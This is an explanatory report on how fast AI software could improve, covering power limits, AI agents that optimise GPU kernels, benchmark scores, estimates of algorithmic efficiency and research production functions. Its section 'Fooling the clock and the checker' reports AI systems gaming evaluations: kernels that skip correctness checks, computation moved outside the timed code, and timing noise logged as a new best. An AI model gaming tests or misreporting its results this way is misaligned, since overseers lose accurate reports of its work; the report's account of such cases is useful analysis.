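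Running copies faster takes disproportionately more computing power, so operators who run them fast also have some protection against a shortage, because they can slow them down. A site running 2,500 copies at 83 tokens a second could lose half its power and still run all of them at 60 tokens a second by moving them onto fewer chips. A site that already runs its copies at the most efficient speed would have to shut down about half of them.

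Large training runs are harder to supply with power because their demand changes abruptly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes tens of thousands of chips raising or lowering their power use at once, for example when they all wait for a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to finish. Cooling also needs power, and a site that cannot remove heat fast enough has to slow its chips even if it has spare electricity. Anthropic lists a sudden shortage of electricity or compute among the things that could slow AI progress.

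## AI systems that speed up their own code

AI systems can rewrite the programs that train and run AI models so that the same chips finish the same calculation sooner, which makes every later run cheaper. AI agents have become very good at this work since 2025. In one of Anthropic's tests, the best models now make a small training program about 70 times faster. A full-sized training run has far less room for improvement, and a typical one could not get even three times faster without changing the arithmetic it does.

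### What makes AI code slow

When a chip trains a model, as when it generates tokens, its arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting. To speed up a program, an engineer first profiles it, recording how long each operation takes. The profile shows which kernels (the small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip) are worth rewriting.

Many kernels do very little arithmetic on a lot of data. Suppose a program doubles a billion numbers, adds a constant to each, and then sets the negative ones to zero. With a separate kernel for each operation, the chip reads all the numbers from memory and writes them back three times. At two bytes a number, each round trip moves 4 gigabytes and takes about 1.2 milliseconds on an H100, much longer than the arithmetic takes. An engineer can fuse the three operations into one kernel, which does all three to each number before writing it back.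 The fused kernel makes one round trip instead of three, so it is about three times as fast.

Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so its speed depends on where the chip keeps the numbers between uses. To multiply two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, a naive kernel that fetches every number from main memory each time would move about 2.2 terabytes, which takes an H100 about 0.66 seconds. A better kernel loads a block of each matrix into the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and does everything it can with those blocks before loading more. With blocks 128 numbers wide, the traffic falls 128-fold and takes about 5 milliseconds. That is still longer than the arithmetic, which would take about 1.1 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, so the best kernels reduce traffic further by sharing blocks between neighbouring groups of arithmetic units.

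FlashAttention, a widely used kernel from 2022, combines both ideas. It computes attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. A simple program writes a table of all pairs of tokens to main memory, and for a 64,000-token text that table has about 4 billion entries. FlashAttention works through the table block by block and never stores all of it.

Lower precision speeds up arithmetic as well as reading from memory. An H100, for example, does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. The coarser rounding changes the results slightly. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so programs that check a rewritten kernel usually accept small differences.

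A training program can also communicate and calculate at the same time, as DeepSeek's large kernel does. If a step needs 6 milliseconds of arithmetic and 3 of communication, overlapping them can cut the total from 9 milliseconds to as little as 6, making the step 1.5 times as fast. Overlapping can at most halve the time, because the slower task still has to finish.

### A loop that rewrites programs

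This work suits AI agents because a computer can check and time each attempt automatically. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, pairs Gemini models with a search method loosely based on evolution. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person first supplies a working program, instructions, and an evaluator that scores new versions. For a kernel, the loop then runs like this:

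1. The system picks some earlier versions from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The system compiles the new version, and drops it if that fails.
4. The evaluator runs the new version on test inputs and compares its output with the original's.
5. If the output is correct, the evaluator times it.
6. The system adds the best correct versions to the database and starts again.

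Always building on the fastest version could leave the search stuck, since a promising design may start out slow. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes a similar system that therefore draws on both the fastest kernels and a varied selection of others.

People still do a good deal to set up and guide the agents. In a contest described in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), people built the tests, told agents where to look for reference code, and switched between GPT and Claude models when progress stalled. The agents wrote the kernels and interpreted the profiles. In the sessions described in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), people sent 162 messages and the agents used tools 11,532 times, or about 71 times per message.

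AI systems that optimize code, like other agents, spend much of their time waiting for tools. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes one run of 40 attempts in which the language model took about 21% of the time and compiling, running and profiling took the other 79%. Even an infinitely fast model would have made that run only about 1.27 times as fast, although a lab with spare chips could reduce the waiting by testing several versions at once.

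Companies already use such loops on their own systems. Meta's KernelEvolve writes kernels for the models that choose advertisements. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), its kernels are competitive with those of human experts and take hours to develop instead of weeks.

### Anthropic's training test

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. The score is the original running time divided by the fastest time the model achieves, averaged over many attempts. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a score of 4.

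In June 2026, Anthropic found that the test had been running on several types of processor, which affected the scores. It repeated the test on one type, with about 30 attempts per model.

| Model | Earlier published score | Score on one type of processor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
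| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4 | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.6 |

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the report that accompanies a new model, gave it a score of 51.9, but the June table lists the published score as 42.4. The improvement of about 15-fold since Opus 4 is on the single type of processor, so it does not depend on which score is right. Persistence also affects the scores. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements, though its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7.

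Scores have levelled off. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by only 14%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 68.5 in July. One likely reason is that a 61-fold speed-up already removes more than 98% of the running time, leaving little to save. Anthropic also introduced a harder version that starts from already optimised code. On that version, Mythos 5 scored 8.4 and Opus 5 scored 14.2, almost four fifths below Opus 5's score on the original. By September, Anthropic no longer relied on these tests because models had passed the human marks on most of them, and it did not run them for Claude Mythos 5.1.

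Anthropic warns that the score depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers should not treat it as a speed-up of real training. It considers comparisons between models, or with a person, more informative. That seems right, but the comparison with a person is also weak, because four to eight hours is a short time to optimise a program.

Another of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up a single kernel. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one with 40 hours, so five times the work yields only 1.5 times the speed-up. Opus 5 reached a 449-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with Anthropic's standard set-up and 427-fold with an experimental one, which suggests that the software around a model can matter as much as the model itself.

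People who work with a better model also get results sooner. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, the general release of Mythos 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot was small, but the time people take to reach a result is a closer measure of research speed than the running time of the finished program.

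### Faster than what?

The same code can be hundreds of times faster or slower than the original, depending on which code researchers compare it with. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents used about 1.9 billion tokens to write three kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip. The kernels ran 93, 181 and 1,101 times faster than plain versions in PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks. They were also significantly faster than kernels from FlashInfer, a library written for speed, so the agents did more than fix slow code. But a company already using FlashInfer would probably gain far less than a 1,101-fold speed-up.

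Gains are smaller for common operations, which PyTorch already handles fairly well. In *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, 2026), an agent made 50 attempts at each kernel in four real models. It beat PyTorch's standard mode on 14 kernels, with speed-ups of 1.5 to 2.8 times in the examples given. PyTorch's automatic optimiser, torch.compile, is harder to beat than the standard mode. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports that its agent's kernels were faster than torch.compile's on 100% of problems in the two easier levels of a standard test and 92% in the hardest.

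*KernelShift* (2026) shows the effect of the baseline most clearly, because it compares coding agents with several kinds of code on Arm processors.

| Code that the agents' kernels competed with | Speed of the agents' kernels relative to it |
|---|---|
| Compiled code that the agents started from | 2.4 to 19.8 times |
| ncnn, an open-source library | up to 2.74 times |
| llama.cpp, a popular program for running models | up to 1.95 times |
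| SIMD Loops, a set of expert-written examples | up to 1.56 times |
| KleidiAI, Arm's own specialised kernels | up to 0.70 times |

The code written by the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, was faster than Arm's kernels on two of six tasks but slower on average. Leading AI labs employ specialists to tune the code they spend the most on, so their main training programs probably resemble Arm's kernels more than the code in the first row.

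### Racing against human records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have competed in it for years. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of quality on eight H100s as quickly as they can. Between 2024 and 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three with faster code and better training methods. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, published in 2025, gave AI agents one record-setting program at a time and asked them to reproduce the next improvement. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

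Newer agents do much better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 unattended runs by 18 models on a related contest to find a better optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. The starting score was 3,290 and the human record was 2,600, with lower scores being better. Fable 5 came closest to the record, scoring 2,726 after 811 experiments, which closed 82% of the gap. It made half of that progress in the first day, and the rest took more than a week.

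The contest mostly rewards changes to the training method, so its scores are not comparable with Anthropic's. After a great deal of human effort, the record was only 21% below the starting score, so an agent that matched it could not have reported a 50-fold gain.

METR uses a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. In its assessment for Anthropic's *System Card* on Mythos 5.1, METR found that the model did much better on this test than Fable 5 and Opus 5, though it thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. METR (2026) later relied mainly on this test when it judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on tests that required more judgement. METR suspects that much real AI research gives slower and more expensive feedback than a speedrun does.

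### Fooling the clock and the checker

A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will also keep those that score well only because of mistakes in the scoring. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which it said made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that some of the GPU kernels it wrote didn't work properly. One kernel, claimed to be about 150 times faster than the original, was actually three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. For example, a kernel could reuse a correct answer that the original program had left in memory.

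More capable models can find subtler tricks. In Anthropic's training test, Mythos Preview moved all the relevant computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded invalid attempts like this from the scores, and people checked the highest scores by hand.

Random variation in timing can also look like a speed-up. While optimising a program for an Anthropic employee, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code. The typical time was 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded a run of 7.473 as a "NEW BEST". That run was 1.4% faster than typical, or about two standard deviations. If timing errors follow a bell curve, one run in 44 should be at least that fast by chance, so 160 repeats would produce three or four.

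Careful timing can prevent much of this. *Ask, Don't Equip* timed competing kernels back to back on the same idle chip. Before each measurement, the researchers cleared one of the chip's fast memories so that no kernel could benefit from data left there by the last one. They reported only ratios because the chip's clock speed could vary. Four separate batches of measurements agreed to within 0.3%, precise enough to expose a false gain of 1.4%.

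### The ceiling for a full training run

Even a genuine speed-up of one kernel may barely affect the whole program. The rule is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a part of the program takes a share f of the running time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

If half of a program becomes 10 times faster, the whole program runs 1.8 times as fast, the same overall speed-up as in the ten-day research project with a 10-fold labour speed-up. If the improved half took no time, the program would be only twice as fast. For a whole program to run 52 times faster, the parts that nobody improved must have taken less than 2% of the original time.

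Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication kernel for Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster and found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. These gains save a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are far smaller than the multiples that agents achieve on test programs.

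Utilisation also limits the total speed-up, however many kernels an agent improves. A program at 40% utilisation could run at most 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times faster, because at the chip's peak rate the same arithmetic would take 40% of the time. Real programs don't reach 100%, partly because of the chips' power limits, so the table also shows the gain from reaching 60%, a more realistic though still ambitious target.

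| Utilisation at the start | Largest possible speed-up | Speed-up from reaching 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60 |
| 2% | 50 | 30 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 |

Meta reached 38 to 43% utilisation when it trained Llama 3 405B, so that run could have been at most 2.3 to 2.6 times faster without reducing the arithmetic. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original program ran below 2% utilisation or the rewrite reduced the arithmetic. Many small, simply written programs are that inefficient. A lab that ran its main training program at 2% would need 20 times as many chips as a competitor at 40%, so its engineers would have strong reason to fix the problem long before an AI agent did.

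Some gains are not subject to this limit. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles an H100's peak rate, which would raise the limit from 2.5 to 5 if the model still learned as well. Better training methods can greatly reduce the arithmetic needed. Agents may also find large savings in code that human specialists have neglected, such as short-lived programs for experiments or kernels for a new kind of chip. A lab that uses much of its compute to run such code could gain more than one that mostly runs a few well-tuned programs.

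For the main training run, even the maximum gain, 2.5-fold, is modest next to the usual pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of a baseline year, algorithmic efficiency triples. At that rate, a 2.5-fold gain equals about ten months of normal software progress, and raising utilisation from 40% to 60% equals between four and five months. Once a lab has made that gain, it can't repeat it until new chips or a new model design make its code inefficient again.

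## Better algorithms and how far they can go

Unlike a faster kernel, which does the same arithmetic in less time, a better algorithm reaches the same result with less arithmetic, so the chip's peak rate doesn't limit how much it can save. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also count better training data, so "algorithm" is used loosely here.

### Measuring the yearly gain

Researchers have to estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They collect models from different years, fit a curve for how capability depends on compute and date, and calculate how much less compute a later method needs for the same result.

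Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of capability was loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss falls as a model gets more weights (N) and more training data (D), and they allowed both to become more effective each year. Leaving out the error that no model can avoid, their formula is

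loss = A ÷ (N × e^(gt))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(ht))^β,

where t is the number of years since a starting date and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. If g is 0.5, for example, a model of a given size performs a year later as if it had 65% more weights. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at the combined rate g + h.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of nearly 3-fold a year. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the gain would be 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison between actual models in the data showed a gain even half that large.

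A simpler method is to pick a test score and track how the smallest training run that reaches it shrinks over time. This can go badly wrong when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly for a year, that fivefold gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

That example comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The review compares the 2024 estimate with three from 2025: one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, one by Ho and a different set of colleagues, and one by Scher. The table adds the range from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

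| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with later data for the range | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and others, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | – | 2 to 6 |

A few estimates are higher still. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests 60-fold a year, though its discussion includes reasons to think the method overestimates. At the low end, Cunningham and colleagues reported a 700-fold gain since 2019 for matching GPT-2, which works out to about 2.5-fold a year.

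The ranges are so wide partly because labs improved their methods and bought more chips at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Labs also differ in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that one developer could need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the whole period it studied. If the best labs also train the largest models, anyone who fits a curve to all the labs will attribute gains to the wrong cause. Whitfill argues that correcting for this could cut the 22,000-fold figure by about a factor of ten. The evidence for a gain of several-fold a year is fairly good, but it doesn't support a more exact number.

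### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most features saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so all the features together produced only a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual savings. After adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested themselves, they could still explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

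They found most of the rest by training models of several sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM after 2017. In their experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimated a saving of about 77-fold at the scale of large training runs in 2017. The advantage grew without any improvement to the transformer because it made better use of each increase in compute.

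The second large gain came from a change in how labs divide compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 analysis, Kaplan et al., had led labs to build models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that weights and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. The earlier approach wasted little compute in small models, but the waste grew with model size.

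| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else in the analysis | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. If a lab trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts models, their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2-fold, by the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Measured against the transformer, there is no progress.

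These results rest on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations and the table describes training runs about 100,000 times larger. The work may also understate how much depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute, to 7-fold or 20-fold.

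If most gains depend on scale, algorithms would improve more slowly once a lab's compute stopped growing. Forethought calculated from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew as it actually did, but only every 13 months for training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Even at fixed compute, most of the gain came from the invention of the transformer, which can't be repeated.

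Cunningham and colleagues offer a reason for more optimism. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for and find other kinds of improvement. Forethought adds that larger training runs may reveal methods that nobody could have noticed at today's scale, so future progress could be faster or slower than the past suggests. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a review of past advances, found that the largest needed a lot of compute to develop and test, which would also hold back automated researchers.

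Better data probably explains much of the remaining gain. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Labs have meanwhile replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and with examples written by other models. DistilBERT, an early small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so imitation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but doesn't by itself produce a better model than the original.

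### The falling price of a score

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, and they have fallen faster than most estimates of algorithmic efficiency suggest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

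The price of reaching a given score depends on more than software, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar and companies can change their profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall may come from shrinking profit margins.

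One reader objected that investors subsidise AI companies' losses. Subsidies lower prices, but they affect the rate of decline only if they keep growing. For subsidies alone to halve the price every year, a company that first charged its full cost would have to charge half of that cost after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Growing subsidies could explain part of a 13-fold fall for a year or two, but probably not for five.

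*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to isolate the gain from software. It used only open models, which many companies can compete to serve, and divided out the falling price of hardware. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which compares several such estimates, that left an algorithmic gain of about 3-fold a year. If the same gain applied to Roodman and Bye's tests, everything else would account for the remaining 4.3-fold. The two studies cover different models and periods, so this is only a rough split.

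The software part of the price of a given score can fall even when training becomes less efficient. A company can train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends, until it matches a larger model. Training then takes more compute than necessary, but each answer costs less.

### Copies, speed or capability

A lab can use a gain in training efficiency to make the same model with less compute or to make a better one. Suppose a new method can match an old model with a hundredth of the training compute. If the lab keeps weights and data in the Chinchilla balance, the new model has a tenth of the weights and trains on a tenth of the data. Each token then needs about a tenth of the arithmetic, so the same chips can run 10 times as many copies.

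The lab could instead run fewer copies at higher speed. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the shortest time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, which would make the smaller model's top speed about 3.2 times higher.

| Training compute for the new model | Capability | Copies on the same chips | Top speed of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the old amount | Same as before | 10 times as many | 3.2 times as fast |
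| 1/10 of the old amount | As if from 10 times the old compute | 3.2 times as many | 1.8 times as fast |
| The old amount | As if from 100 times the old compute | Same as before | Same as before |

The last two columns can't both apply at once, because a copy running at top speed uses the chips much less efficiently. In this example, a 100-fold gain in training efficiency therefore never makes the AI think 100 times faster.

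Larger gains would probably bring a mixture of more copies, faster thinking and greater capability. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times faster and significantly more capable. On this guess, most of the increase goes into numbers and capability, and very little into serial speed.

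More copies may be a poor substitute for a more capable model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in standard economic models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and treats the share of research tasks AI can do at all as a separate quantity, which extra copies don't raise.

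### How much room remains

The same Forethought paper gives the best-developed estimate of where software gains end, using human learning as a yardstick. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 30 years of learning take about 10²⁴ operations. Forethought assumes that training the first AI able to fully automate AI research will take about 10²⁸. Human learning would then be about 10,000 times more efficient, a difference of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Because both numbers are uncertain, Forethought uses a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

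The comparison shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible, but it isn't quite fair. A baby's brain starts with structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and the 10²⁴ figure leaves out that search. Still, the genome can hold only about a billion bits, so it can't contain much of what an adult expert knows.

Machines could also learn more efficiently than humans do. Forethought lists ways this might happen and guesses at the gain from each.

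| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

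Multiplied together, these come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the high end to 10 because it seemed extreme and some items may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute from chips and software together has recently grown 10-fold a year, and at that rate this progress would take 6 to 16 years. At the 3-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found for software alone, it would take about 13 to 34 years.

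*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) earlier estimated the possible gains from software at about 13 orders of magnitude, compared with 6 from better chip technology and 5 from making more chips on Earth. The software estimate falls within Forethought's later range, but Davidson worked on both, so the agreement is weak evidence.

The largest item in the table depends on the Chinchilla balance of 20 pieces of data per weight. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, which Forethought treats as weights, and takes in about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. At that balance, it would need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces, which would take more than 60 million years to collect at the same rate. On this view, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it gets, and a much smaller one that learned for much longer could do as well with far less computation.

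James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this part of the estimate. It implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years, which he discusses in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson. The Chinchilla balance comes from experiments on transformers that predict text, and nobody has shown that it applies to brains or to whatever design might replace the transformer.

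The result also depends heavily on what counts as a piece of data. With the constants from the original Chinchilla study, the possible saving is nearly 50,000-fold if the senses deliver one useful piece a second, but only about 200-fold if they deliver 1,000. Dropping this item from the table would still leave 3 to 9 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, though all the other numbers in the table are guesses too.

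These limits concern how capable a model could become with a fixed amount of training compute. A lab couldn't necessarily shrink the training of an expert-level AI by the same factor, since some minimum of computation must remain. The limits are also far beyond anything researchers have observed. The largest fall in required compute that *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports is 8,000-fold, which is less than four orders of magnitude and applies only to modest capabilities. Large further gains are probably possible, but the evidence doesn't show whether the ceiling is a thousand times above present methods or a trillion times above them.

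### What a proved limit looks like

OpenAI has published a proof of the exact limit for one important operation, matrix multiplication. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, so doubling n makes the work 8 times larger. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). When his method is applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, doubling n makes the work only 7 times larger, so the work grows roughly as n^2.81.

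Over the following decades, researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that reached 9/4, or 2.25, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave an explicit version. On 24 November, OpenAI released a partly computer-checked proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that an exponent of 9/4 contradicts a long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices takes hardly more work than writing down their entries.

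However, an exponent describes only how fast the work grows for very large matrices. The number of operations is closer to c × n^2.25, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the constant c is small. With the same constant as the ordinary method, the new one would need about 860 times fewer operations for matrices with 8,192 rows. With a constant 10,000 times larger, it would need about 12 times as many operations as the ordinary method, and would save work only for matrices with more than roughly 215,000 rows. The earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them in practice.

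Fewer operations may not save time either. Strassen's method replaces some multiplications with extra additions and more movement of data, and chips already spend much of their time waiting for data. When a model writes for a single user, it multiplies each matrix by only one column of numbers. Faster methods for multiplying large matrices don't help here, because this step still takes one multiplication per weight, so the discovery does not increase the serial speed of one copy.

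The limit on matrix multiplication doesn't set a limit for AI either, because a model can skip multiplications. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 3% of its weights for each token, and nobody has proved how small that share could become.

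## Why faster thinking does not speed up research one for one

Researchers find faster code and better algorithms by thinking of changes and testing them, and the tests need chips. If a lab's AI systems did ten times as much research work on the same chips, its software would probably improve only about two to four times as fast. That range is rough because nobody has good measurements of how much thinking can replace experiments.

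### One idea from proposal to adoption

Suppose a researcher thinks of a design change that might let a model learn from less data. Toner and colleagues divide the work that follows into scientist tasks, such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and engineer tasks, such as writing code and fixing bugs. Faster thinking speeds up nearly all of these tasks, but it doesn't make a training run finish sooner. The table lists the steps a lab would take to test the idea, with invented but plausible times.

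| Step | Days at human speed | Days with thinking 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Read earlier work and propose the change | 3 | 0.3 |
| Write and debug the code | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for free chips | 3 | 3 |
| Train small models with and without the change | 4 | 4 |
| Analyse the results | 3 | 0.3 |
| Train a larger model to see if the gain holds | 10 | 10 |
| Get managers to approve the change | 4 | 4 |
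| Collect evidence from users of a trial version | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 30.1 |

The idea reaches the product only 1.3 times as fast, and even instant thought would save just 11 of the 40 days. The wait for chips could also grow, since researchers who think faster will want to run more tests. One of the AI researchers Forethought interviewed thought a backlog of experiments already existed. A company could, however, shorten the four days for approval by letting AI systems decide, though humans would lose some control.

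As in the earlier example of a ten-day project, these times understate the gain for a whole lab, because a lab tests many ideas at once. Estimating that gain requires a formula relating research output to both labour and chips.

### Combining labour and compute

Economists call such a formula a production function. Let L be the amount of research labour, K the experiment compute, and research output the rate at which software improves, all measured relative to today. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested

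research output = L^0.55 × K^0.45.

With ten times the labour and the same chips, output rises by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that by the same formula a lab needs about 3.5 times the labour to double its output.

Greenblatt's formula is a special case in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1. When σ is lower, labour is a worse replacement for compute. Kwa illustrates the extremes with shoes and spreads. Extra left shoes are useless without right ones, so σ is zero, while margarine can replace butter almost completely, so σ is very high. The general formula is

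research output = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where a is the weight on compute. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L). Ten times the labour then gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times the output. More labour shrinks only the second term, so no amount of it can give more than 2. This is the same calculation as Amdahl's law for a program of which only half can run faster.

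The next table keeps compute fixed and uses equal weights wherever σ is below 1.

| Assumption | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| Greenblatt's exponents (σ = 1) | 3.5 | 13 | no limit |
| σ = 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| σ = 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Only compute matters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

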